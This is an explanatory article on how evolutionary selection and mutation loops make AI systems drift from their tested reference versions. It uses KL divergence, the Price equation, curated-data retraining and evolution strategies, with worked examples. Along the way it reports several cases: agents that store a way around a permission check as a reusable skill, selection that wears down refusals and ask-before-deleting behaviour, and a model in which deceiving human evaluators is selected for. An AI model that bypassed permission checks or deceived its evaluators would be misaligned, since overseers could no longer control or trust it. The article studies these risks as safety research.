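# Distribution drift in evolutionary loops that select and rewrite AI systems

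## What an evolutionary loop is and what a model can drift from

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modeled on natural selection. These methods make varied copies of a design, measure how well each one does, keep the better ones and start again from those. Engineers have applied them to robot controllers and to formulas that predict who will repay a loan. More recently, they have applied them to systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it and can now also write code and operate software. After many rounds, a system can behave differently from the version its developers trained and tested, and it can also receive different inputs. Distribution drift is the growth of either difference from round to round. "Distribution" here means the probabilities of the system's possible responses or of the various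 inputs it receives.

The vocabulary comes from biology with little change. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models AI improvement as evolution. It treats the inherited configuration of a model or agent as heritable characteristics, one cycle of improvement as the reproductive cycle, and selection among existing variants as natural selection.

### One turn of the loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is everything around the model that lets it act: its instructions (the prompt), its stored notes (the memory), its tools and the code that controls them. In a hypothetical but typical generation of an evolutionary loop, one such agent, the parent, solves 30 of 50 programming tasks. A second program writes four children, each a copy of the parent with one change, such as a reworded prompt or a new rule for retrying failed tests. The children solve 28,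 31, 33 and 36 of the same 50 tasks. The loop keeps the child that solved 36 as the next parent and drops the other three. The number of tasks an agent solves is its fitness score, and the 50 tasks are the selection set. None of these tasks tests whether the new parent declines harmful requests as often as the old one did.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write such a round as three operations on a state S_t, which comprises the computing substrate, the agent's stored artifacts (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and the model's parameters:

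candidates: D_t ~ Q(· | S_t, X_t)

choice: Δ_t ~ Select(D_t)

commitment: S_{t+1} = F(S_t, Δ_t)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". An updater uses the current state and some experience X_t to generate a set of candidate changes D_t, an evaluator guides the choice of one change Δ_t, and the system with that change becomes the next state. The notation does not guarantee that an accepted change improves the system or keeps it safe. The third line separates a loop from a single run of optimization. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that accepted changes persist and influence later behaviour or later updates, so an unsafe memory or an unreliable skill can become an input to the next round.

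The fitness score is a proxy for something the designers want but cannot easily measure. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives the example of a credit model. Evolution maximizes the model's accuracy on past data, while the real aim is to allocate loans efficiently and within legal and moral norms.

Loops differ in what they change. Some change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Evolution strategies (ES), for example, add random noise to the weights, score the noisy copies and move the weights toward the better ones. Other loops change the training data, as in SEAL, where a language model writes the data it then trains on. Others leave the model alone and rewrite the harness. Meta-Harness, one of the systems that *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compares, uses a coding agent to edit the prompt, the memory and skill files and the controller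 code, and accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on a set of validation tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is also in this group.

How much of the loop runs without people also varies. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, require that an agent's changes come from its own experience and have a lasting effect on what it does, but they describe evolution with no human intervention as a goal, not the norm. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that "led" means under human supervision and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous, so this is not a closed loop.

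### Two senses of drift

Measuring drift requires a fixed reference model, usually the version that developers trained and tested before the loop began.

A system receives input x with probability ρ(x) and gives response y to it with probability π(y | x). The tests of the reference model measured π_ref on inputs that followed ρ_ref. After t generations, the system has become π_t and its inputs follow ρ_t. The system's behaviour has drifted if π_t has moved away from π_ref, and its inputs have drifted if ρ_t has moved away from ρ_ref. Either kind of drift alone is enough to make the old test results a poor guide.

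*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes a hospital agent that modifies itself as it gathers experience, while its inputs also drift because staff upgrade scanners and revise protocols and the mix of patients changes. The agent may then adapt to a distribution that no longer matches the clinic. The fault is hard to diagnose because neither the agent nor its surroundings provide a stable reference.

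Inputs can change for reasons outside the system, such as new scanners, or because of what the system did earlier. In the second case, drift in behaviour causes drift in inputs. Suppose a robot chooses its own practice tasks, and one accepted change makes it slightly more likely to avoid stairs. It then gathers less experience of stairs, so the next version learns from fewer examples and may avoid them more. A fixed test set may not expose this. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that benchmark scores may be misleadingly high if the robot avoids situations in which it is likely to fail.

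*Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous drift, defined as "distributional change induced by a system's own prior decisions". It gives a hypothetical example from telecommunications in which every step is an ordinary operation. An agent that runs a phone network finds a new written procedure and applies it, and the new configuration changes the measurements that the network emits. Engineers then train an anomaly detector on those measurements and put it into service. The detector's explanations change which documents a fault-finding agent cites, and those citations enter the collection that supplies the agents' evidence and the next training data. When quality later falls, several alarms may go off at once, and engineers cannot tell from separate alarms which link in the chain to block.

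Endogenous drift is related to two older ideas. Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the population they predict; Darbari and colleagues treat it as the special case with a single deployed model. Model collapse is the loss of diversity that follows when a model trains indiscriminately on machine-made text. A loop can drift endogenously without collapsing, for instance if its outputs stay varied while the tasks it attracts change.

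### Measuring the distance

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, turns "far from the reference" into a number. For a current distribution P and a reference distribution Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

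Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Suppose that the reference model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that a later version refuses with probability 0.8 and complies with probability 0.2. Then

D = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444 nats.

Swapping the roles of the two versions gives 0.0367 nats, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction. The measure also depends on the ratios of the probabilities. A fall in refusals from 0.6 to 0.5 is the same ten-point change but gives only 0.0204 nats, because compliance was already common and did not double.

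For a language model, the outcomes are whole responses, and a researcher averages the divergence over some collection of prompts. The average depends heavily on which prompts are included. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request like the one above, and behaviour on the other 999 has not changed, the average is about 0.00004 nats. The model would then seem almost unchanged, even though its rate of compliance with the harmful request had doubled.

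### Splitting a change into selection and transmission

KL divergence gives the size of a movement and no information about its cause. For causes, biology has a simple piece of accounting, the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It concerns the population average of some trait z. Here z is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Let w be the relative fitness of a variant: the number of children it leaves, divided by the average number across the population. Let Δz be the average difference between a variant's children and the variant itself. From one generation to the next, the average trait z̄ changes by

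Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w · Δz]

where E is the average over the parents and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if variants with a high z tend to leave more children and negative if they tend to leave fewer. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) labels the first term "selection" and the second "transmission".

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in two steps. First, selection changes each variant's share from x to x · w. The average trait therefore moves from Σ x · z to Σ x · w · z, and since w averages 1, the difference is the covariance of w and z. Second, children differ from their parents, which adds Σ x · w · Δz.

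In a hypothetical population, two variants are equally common. The cautious variant refuses 100% of harmful requests and leaves 0.8 children on average, while the compliant variant refuses 90% and leaves 1.2. Each child's refusal rate is 2 percentage points lower than its parent's.

| Variant | Share before | Refusal rate | Children left | Share after | Children's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
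| Cautious | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Compliant | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

The average refusal rate starts at 0.95. The change in shares alone would lower it to 0.4 · 1.00 + 0.6 · 0.90 = 0.94, so the selection term is −0.01. The covariance formula gives the same result, ½ · (−0.2) · (0.05) + ½ · (0.2) · (−0.05) = −0.01. The loss of 0.02 in each child then lowers the average to 0.92, so the transmission term is −0.02. Two thirds of the fall would have happened even if both variants had left the same number of children.

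Fitness itself can take the place of z. If children inherit their parents' fitness unchanged, the transmission term is zero and average fitness rises by its variance divided by its mean. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, the increase is 0.04, from 1.00 to 1.04, so a developer who tracked only reproductive success would see an improvement. Harris stresses that fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise once mutation is appreciable.

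Many loops keep a single survivor, like the coding agent described earlier, and the candidates can then serve as the population. The selection term is the survivor's refusal rate minus the candidates' average, and the transmission term is the candidates' average minus the parent's rate. Suppose the parent refused 95% of harmful requests and its four candidates, in ascending order of score, refuse 95%, 94%, 93% and 90%, an average of 93%. Rewriting the agent lowered the refusal rate by two points on average, and selecting the top scorer lowered it by another three.

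The mechanisms of drift can be sorted by which of these two terms they act on. A score that tends to be higher for candidates that refuse less acts on the selection term. So does noise in the scores, because a candidate that wins by luck still produces all the children and passes on its other traits. Luck favours no direction on average, but a single line of descent can still move in one direction by chance. The chance part of its movement is random drift, which biologists call genetic or neutral drift. Random changes to weights, training on self-generated data, and rewriting prompts, memory or code all act on the transmission term, because they make a child differ from its parent before anything scores it. However, a system that filters its own outputs before training on them carries out a small selection inside the transmission term.

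The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population, but it needs new measurements every generation and cannot make forecasts by itself. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it from natural selection to learning algorithms. Here, the equation helps locate the source of drift. Most single mutations in biology are small, but Harris notes that an AI that designs its successor may produce something that has little in common with its parent after one generation. The transmission term could therefore be large. *Qualia & Natural Selection* adds that when this term far outweighs selection, the selected result is no longer stable.

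### When drift becomes a safety problem

Every improvement also moves the model away from the reference, so a developer who forbade all drift would prevent the loop from improving the model. For example, a version that refuses the harmful request above with probability 0.98 is 0.0513 nats from the reference model, which refuses it with probability 0.9. That is farther from the reference than the worse version, which refuses it with probability 0.8.

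Gong and colleagues say that persistent change is not necessarily unsafe and that one isolated failure is not an evolutionary risk. They compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer and keeps nothing. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high task score with it and applies it in later work, and a model that trains on that work may inherit the shortcut. They consider drift a safety problem when a change weakens a safety property and the effect lasts into later versions, influences the choice of later changes or passes to successor systems. Loss of capability is a separate matter, since a model that forgets some chemistry has drifted but may not have violated any safety constraint. Drift that nobody has measured is also a practical danger, because people may keep trusting the system based on tests that an ancestor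 passed.

The same paper, from September 2026, sorts evolutionary risks into six manifestations:

- Intent drift: successive updates shift the agent's priorities, for example from reliable findings toward publishable ones.
- Error accumulation and amplification: later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- Experience contamination: false, biased or hostile information enters the material that the system keeps.
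- Safety-property erosion: a constraint that used to hold weakens while task performance rises.
- Evaluator drift and selection distortion: the standard of judgement changes, or a fixed but biased standard keeps favouring the wrong candidates.
- Risk inheritance and propagation: unsafe tendencies reach descendants or other systems through data, merged models or shared skills.

A second classification sorts such changes by where they reside or take effect: the agent's stored state, the model's parameters, the evaluation and feedback, the computing substrate, or the update procedure together with other systems that adapt in response. The six manifestations overlap, and one update can produce several of them.

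This is useful as a map, but it doesn't show how often drift occurs. Gong and colleagues concede that much of the research they cite under intent drift does not by itself establish drift across updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey that examines endogenous drift in systems that nobody is attacking, finds the same gap. Existing studies show harmful transfer from experience and accumulation under attack, but not how often benign self-evolution drifts.

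## How repeated selection shifts what a model does

Selection also happens without whole agents competing, when a model trains on outputs that somebody has picked, because the picks determine which behaviours the next version produces more often. For example, Midjourney generates four images from a written description, and the user asks for a larger version of a favourite. The dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, so a model that trains on it learns from many images that users picked over the alternatives.

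Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turn this practice into a loop:

1. The current model p_t produces K samples independently.
2. A judge picks one of them. Sample x_k wins with probability e^{r(x_k)} / (e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_K)}), where the reward r(x) measures how much the judge likes x.
3. The next model p_{t+1} trains on the picks.

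Under this rule, a sample whose reward is one point higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be selected. The model learns to imitate the selected samples without receiving the rewards or the rejected samples.

### Selection as reweighting

Take one behaviour x. Any of the K samples could be x, and each sample wins in proportion to the exponential of its reward. If the next model reproduces the picks exactly, then

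p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[ K · e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_{K−1})}) ]

where the average E runs over the K−1 competitors. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K turns the denominator into the mean of e^r over the samples. When K is large, that mean is close to E_t[e^r], the average of e^r under the current model. The formula becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E_t[e^r].

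Each round therefore multiplies a behaviour's probability by the exponential of its reward, and the denominator rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Over t rounds, the exponentials multiply, so p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · e^{t·r(x)}.

Suppose a model has three behaviours with starting shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the judge gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | Variance of reward | KL divergence from start (nats) |
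|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 | 0.20 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 1.94 | 0.07 | 4.22 |

After five rounds, the behaviour that was rarest at the start makes up about 94% of the total, and the model is 4.2 nats from where it started. The distance can't grow much further, since it would be only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats if that behaviour took over completely. All three behaviours were present at the start, and selection only changed their shares. But a tester who sampled 100 responses from the first model would have had a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour that dominates five rounds later.

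A small K slows this down. The factor inside the average above is always less than K, so with two samples per contest a behaviour's share can at most double each round, and the rarest behaviour could hold at most 32% after five rounds.

The large-K formula also matches the optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximizes a model's expected reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the initial model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection and retraining give the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t. Five rounds correspond to a β of 0.2 and fifty rounds to 0.02, so running more rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty on drift.

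### Why reward rises and variety disappears

In the large-K limit, the average of e^r rises in each round by its variance divided by its mean. This is Fisher's theorem with e^r in the role of fitness. For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

(K−1)/K · Var_t[e^r] / e^{r*}

where r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. So the average keeps rising as long as behaviours differ in reward. It can't rise past e^{r*}, however, which means that all the increases together have a finite sum and the variance must shrink to zero. It need not shrink from the first round. In the table it grows for two rounds, while the better behaviours are still gaining ground, and then collapses.

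The same paper proves that if the first model gives the top-reward behaviours positive probability, the process converges to that model's distribution restricted to those behaviours. Behaviours that tie for the top reward keep their original relative proportions, and all others disappear. The theorems assume an ideal learner that can represent any distribution and fits the picks perfectly, with a judge who never changes.

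The experiments use a less ideal learner, an image generator first trained on CIFAR-10. This dataset contains small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images and used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

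### Traits that the score ignores

A further experiment in the same paper is closer to an evolutionary loop, where the score is a proxy. It rewarded the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever class that was, rather than rewarding aeroplanes directly. The reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Average reward rose, as the theorem predicts, and the proportions of the ten classes, nearly equal at the start, became more and more unequal.

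The selection term of the Price equation covers this case. With large K, relative fitness is e^r / E_t[e^r], so one round of selection changes the average of any trait z by

Cov_t(e^r, z) / E_t[e^r].

Selection can shift the trait z even when z isn't in the reward, as long as z correlates with something that is. For example, the three behaviours in the table could be ways of cleaning up a disk. The common one always asks before it deletes files, the 9% one asks half the time, and the rare one never asks. The judge rewards only the amount of space freed. At the start, the model asks in 94.5% of cases, and after five rounds it asks in 3.2%.

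Caution often lowers the reward, so the two are negatively correlated. Suppose that two variants are equally good at the task, but the cautious one earns 0.1 less reward because it spends time on checks. Each round multiplies the odds in its favour by e^{−0.1} ≈ 0.905. Starting from a share of 95%, the cautious variant falls below half after 30 rounds and to 11% after 50. The score does not penalise caution directly, and the change in any single round is small enough to overlook. To stop the decline, a developer would have to give variants at least 0.1 extra reward for making the checks.

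*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an environment that rewards caution only some of the time. Each copy of an agent takes either a task action or a conduct action, which follows a rule at the expense of the task. The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. If every copy takes the task action, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage can avoid this by dividing its copies between the two actions.

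*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses the same evolutionary framework and proves that the best share of copies taking an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Here, 20% of copies should choose conduct. If the environment rewarded conduct in only 1% of generations, the best share would be 1%. In this model, selection preserves caution in proportion to how often the environment rewards it, regardless of how much the designers think is needed. The result assumes that all copies face the same conditions at once and that those that choose wrongly leave no descendants. Selection is less harsh when a developer keeps backups, and a rare reward for conduct may then not protect it at all.

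### Searching harder for the wrong target

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* contains a theorem on whether a more capable search can compensate for a flawed score. In the theorem's model, an agent's behaviour is a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions. In each generation, the agent creates n variants, each of which closes a random part of the gap to the evaluator's target. The evaluator keeps the closest variant, and learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The loss from imperfect behaviour is the KL divergence between the truly best probabilities and the agent's.

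If the evaluator's target is wrong, the agent converges to that wrong target, and measured progress is just as fast as it would be with a correct evaluator. A larger n makes the agent reach the wrong target sooner. In the paper's numerical example, learning alone shrinks the loss at a long-run rate of 0.21 per generation, and adding a single variant raises the rate to 0.82.

In a numerical example, the agent starts at 0.4, the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.8. The true loss starts at 0.081 nats, falls as the agent approaches 0.6, and then climbs to 0.105 nats as the agent settles near 0.8. The final version is worse than the original, although the evaluator's score improved throughout. The evaluator's record would not show when the true loss began to rise.

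In the theorem's model, a second lineage that already behaves correctly eventually outgrows the misguided one, because real outcomes determine which lineages reproduce. This recovery can be very slow when the wrong target is close to the right one. A loop that ranks candidates by the flawed score and has no other lineage to fall back on does not recover this way.

### When systems design their successors

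So far the set of behaviours has been fixed, but a system that writes its own successor can add to it. Harris models this as an endlessly branching tree of programs. A program proposes each possible successor with a probability that depends on the program, not on its overseers. People control fitness, meaning how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Harris assumes that designs never recur and that programs don't communicate, merge their code or adjust their designs to the rest of the population. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

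In this model, fitness can even fall to zero, for instance if each program proposes exactly one successor and each successor is worse, which leaves selection nothing to choose between. When there are several branches, long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent,

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^{1/s} as s → ∞

where Z_n(s) is the total mass of descendants that one copy of program n has after s generations. It is the average growth factor of the whole line. A branch whose exponent is below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well its founder scored. A mediocre program that designs excellent successors can therefore win, and the trait that made it win may never have shown up in its own score.

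Harris adds two assumptions that guarantee high fitness in the long run. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only copies of itself. Almost the entire population then ends up arbitrarily close to the highest reachable fitness. Locking resembles an archive of old versions that stay in the competition. It protects the score a lineage has achieved, but not the behaviour of any particular version. Locked copies of a carefully tested ancestor would survive, but their share of the population would go to zero once the search could reach anything that scored higher.

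Harris then splits fitness into a part from real capability and a part from deceiving human evaluators. If fitness is the sum of the two parts and they evolve independently, both converge to their maximum under the same assumptions. This holds however small deception's contribution to fitness is. Independence matters because it means deceptive programs are no worse at designing capable successors. If deception came at the expense of capability, the highest total fitness might not have both parts at their maximum.

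Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the specific pressure to deceive evaluators, though systems could still find ways to raise a test score without doing the intended work. Even if the population converges perfectly to maximum fitness, its programs may not be very useful. When a program's expected usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with its fitness, average usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness, whatever that is. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, a tiny remaining share of them is enough to break that guarantee.

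### When the judge changes too

A loop's judge may be a changing group of people, or a model that developers retrain along with everything else. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the picks come from malicious users, who choose according to a different reward r̃. For large K, the genuine users' average of e^r then changes in each round by

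(1 − φ) · Var_t[e^r] / E_t[e^r] + φ · Cov_t[e^r, e^{r̃}] / E_t[e^{r̃}].

The variance term is never negative, but the covariance term can be positive or negative, and when it is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed. Wei and Zhang prove bounds of this form for finite K. Malicious users whose tastes overlap with those of genuine users don't stop the average from rising. Users who pick at random contribute a covariance of zero and only slow the rise.

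A modest number of errors in users' preferences can reverse the direction of drift if they all push the same way. Wei and Zhang gave simulated users a ranking of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with aeroplanes at the top, and reversed up to 20% of the users' pairwise preferences. When an algorithm chose which preferences to reverse, the image model came to produce mostly classes from the bottom of the ranking. When the reversals were random, the model still produced a reasonable proportion of the top two classes, though results varied widely between runs.

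Judges may also change because of what the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' taste as a list of numbers w_t, one for each feature of the output, such as tone or topic. After every round, taste moves part of the way toward the average features of the new model's output:

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) · w_t + β · (average features of p_{t+1}).

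Here β is the speed at which taste adapts (unrelated to the β in RLHF). An output's reward is how well its features match current taste, and a constant τ sets how strongly users' choices depend on that reward.

With a fixed judge, the behaviour with the highest reward wins even if it starts out rare. If the judge's taste shifts toward what the model does, a behaviour can instead win because it started out common. Suppose two behaviours have unrelated features, taste adapts fully in each round (β = 1), and τ = 5. The reward of a behaviour is then its current share. A behaviour that starts at 55% goes to 67%, 92% and 99.9% in three rounds. If it starts at 45%, the other behaviour takes over in the same steps. The starting shares decide which behaviour wins, and the final judge gives either winner nearly the maximum reward.

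Wei and colleagues prove that when the model trains only on picks, any single behaviour can be a resting point, where the model produces only that behaviour and users' taste matches it. If no other behaviour has the same features and the system starts close enough to such a point, it converges there, which they call "winner lock-in". The convergence proof covers a narrow range of starting points. When the behaviours have unrelated features, it requires that the behaviour already make up more than 87.5% of the model's output.

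Their CIFAR-10 experiments began far outside that range, with each class at about 10%. Users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes above 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model toward cats. This is good evidence of lock-in, but it is weak evidence about changing taste because users' preferences changed little. With β = 0.01, 82% of the weight of the initial preference remained after 20 rounds, so users whose preferences never changed would probably have produced much the same result. When Wei and colleagues varied β, it mainly changed how fast preferences moved.

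Self-rewarding models go a step further by scoring their own outputs, so the judge and the model share the same weights. The equations above don't describe this case exactly, because a training step could change the judge in ways other than making it favour common outputs. But the example with β = 1 shows that if a model's scores come to favour the outputs it already produces most often, agreement between the model and its judge is not evidence that either is still near the reference.

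### How much reference data is enough

All three analyses of picked data also examine the same remedy, which is to mix fresh reference data into every round. Let s be the share of training data that comes from picks:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · (share of x among the picks).

Every behaviour therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − s of its reference probability. With half reference data, a behaviour that made up 10% of the reference can't fall below 5%. This bound doesn't tightly limit how common a rare behaviour can become.

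Wei and colleagues derive the resting point for a fixed judge and large K. Applying their formula to the three behaviours from the start of this section, with the first model as the reference, gives these long-run values:

| Reference data in each round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.61 |
| 50% | 51.9% | 7.1% | 41.0% | 1.22 |
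| 80% | 81.9% | 10.7% | 7.4% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 87.7% | 10.2% | 2.1% | 0.01 |

When half the data is reference data, collapse is prevented, but the rarest behaviour still grows from 1% to 41%. Even with 90% reference data, the rarest behaviour doubles, although the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on the KL divergence from the reference, but only if reference data makes up more than (K−1)/K of each round's training set, where K is the number of images in each contest. With four images, the share must be over 75%, and at 90% the limit is 0.41 nats. As K grows, the required share approaches 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the intense selection in the table. In their experiment with the confidence reward, the ten classes stayed roughly equal with only two thirds reference data, while average reward rose and then levelled off.

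Wei and Zhang report that adding real data is not a sufficient defence against malicious picks. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it gives only a lower bound on genuine users' reward. The evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where adding real images pulled the class proportions back toward the real data but not toward what users preferred. Wei and Zhang wanted the model to satisfy its users, so the result falls short of their goal, but it is a partial success for a developer who wants to limit drift from the reference.

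Wei and colleagues prove that when judges change with the model, enough reference data makes the process settle at the same point wherever it starts. The condition is extremely strict at τ = 5, the value in their experiments, where at most about one sample in ten billion can be a picked one. Even when users have almost no preferences, more than five sixths of the data must be reference data. In the experiments, though, 90% reference data was enough to keep class proportions close to uniform, whether users first preferred aeroplanes or cats.

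A smaller amount of reference data was not always enough. Wei and colleagues set a target of at least 8% for each of four protected classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks). They assigned those classes a higher collection cost and started with users who preferred aeroplanes. The results after 20 rounds were as follows.

| Reference set | Share of each round | Cost per round | Lowest protected class |
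|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the paper's algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

With 50% uniform data, all four protected classes missed the target. This was possible because the uniform data guaranteed each class a share of only 5%, half of 10%. The algorithm met the target with less reference data by changing which classes the data came from. Its constraints imply that about 97% of the reference images came from the four protected classes, so the reference set no longer resembles the original distribution. The algorithm protects only the classes listed for it, so a developer can use it only for behaviours known in advance to be at risk.

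## How random mutation moves weights that the task does not test

Selection changes how often a model does things it could already do, while mutation changes the model's weights, including the many that have no effect on the score. This kind of drift is easy to study in evolution strategies because the mutations are random noise and a short formula predicts how far they move the weights.

### One update, step by step

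Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them. One step, which is one generation of the loop, works as follows:

1. Start from the current weights θ_t, a list of d numbers.
2. Draw N lists of random noise, ε_1 to ε_N. Each list has one number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
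3. Build N copies of the model with weights θ_t + σ · ε_i, where σ sets the size of the mutations.
4. Run each copy on the training tasks and record its reward R_i.
5. Convert the rewards to z-scores, Z_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation), so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
6. Update the weights:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_i · ε_i

Here α is the step size. The next parent is the old parent plus a weighted combination of all N mutations, whereas in the coding-agent example a single copy survived. A mutation's weight is positive if its copy scored above average and negative if it scored below.

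ES saves memory because it never computes a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the reward fastest. Qiu and colleagues save more by storing only the random seed behind each list of noise and regenerating the list when they need it. Their copies of the model always choose the most probable next word, so any difference in reward comes from the weights. They used only 30 copies per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

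### Why untested weights move at all

Suppose one weight has no effect on the score, and four copies with z-scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 have noise of 0.5, −1.0, 0.3 and 0.8 on that weight. The products of z-score and noise average about 0.25, so the weight rises by about 0.25α. This happens only because the best copy happened to have high noise on that weight.

The average of Z_i · ε_i is the covariance between score and noise, the same kind of quantity as the selection term in the Price equation. For an untested weight the true covariance is zero, but an estimate from 30 copies almost never is. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, derive how much movement this causes:

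- Once the z-scores are known, the change in the weight is a sum of independent normal variables. It has mean 0 and variance (α²/N²) · ΣZ_i².
- The squares of N z-scores always add up to N, so the variance is α²/N.
- Each step uses fresh noise, so the variances add up to α²T/N after T steps.
- Each of the d weights contributes this amount to the squared length of the total change.

The expected squared distance from the starting weights is therefore

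E‖θ_T − θ_0‖² = α² · d · T / N.

This is a random walk. The steps have no preferred direction, and the distance grows with the square root of their number.

When a model stops improving, the differences in reward between its copies may shrink, but z-score normalization rescales them to the same spread. As long as the copies' rewards differ at all, the random walk continues at full speed after learning has ended. Developers still have a good reason to normalize, since Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that it gives higher rewards.

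Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion weights, using a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies. After 100 steps, the formula gives a squared distance of 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. They trained the model on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps for each:

- Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target.
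- Math problems.
- Chemistry questions.
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text.

They also trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a gradient-based method. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and adjusts the weights to make the above-average ones more probable.

| Last task trained | ES steps so far | Distance by formula | Distance under ES | Distance under GRPO | ES ÷ GRPO |
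|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Math | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 |

The close match means nearly all of the movement is what ES would have produced if the scores had been meaningless. In longer, 500-step runs on a single task, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction, both for this model and for Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 steps. In an idealized gradient method, a weight that doesn't affect the reward has a gradient of zero and doesn't move.

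The formula fails for one small group of weights, those in the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In Llama, these weights moved quickly at first, then almost stopped. Hoy and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for weights that affect the score. Each step multiplies such a weight's distance from its best value by a factor γ below 1, so the variance settles at α² / (N(1 − γ²)) instead of growing without limit, as it does for weights the task does not test.

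### Population size and number of steps

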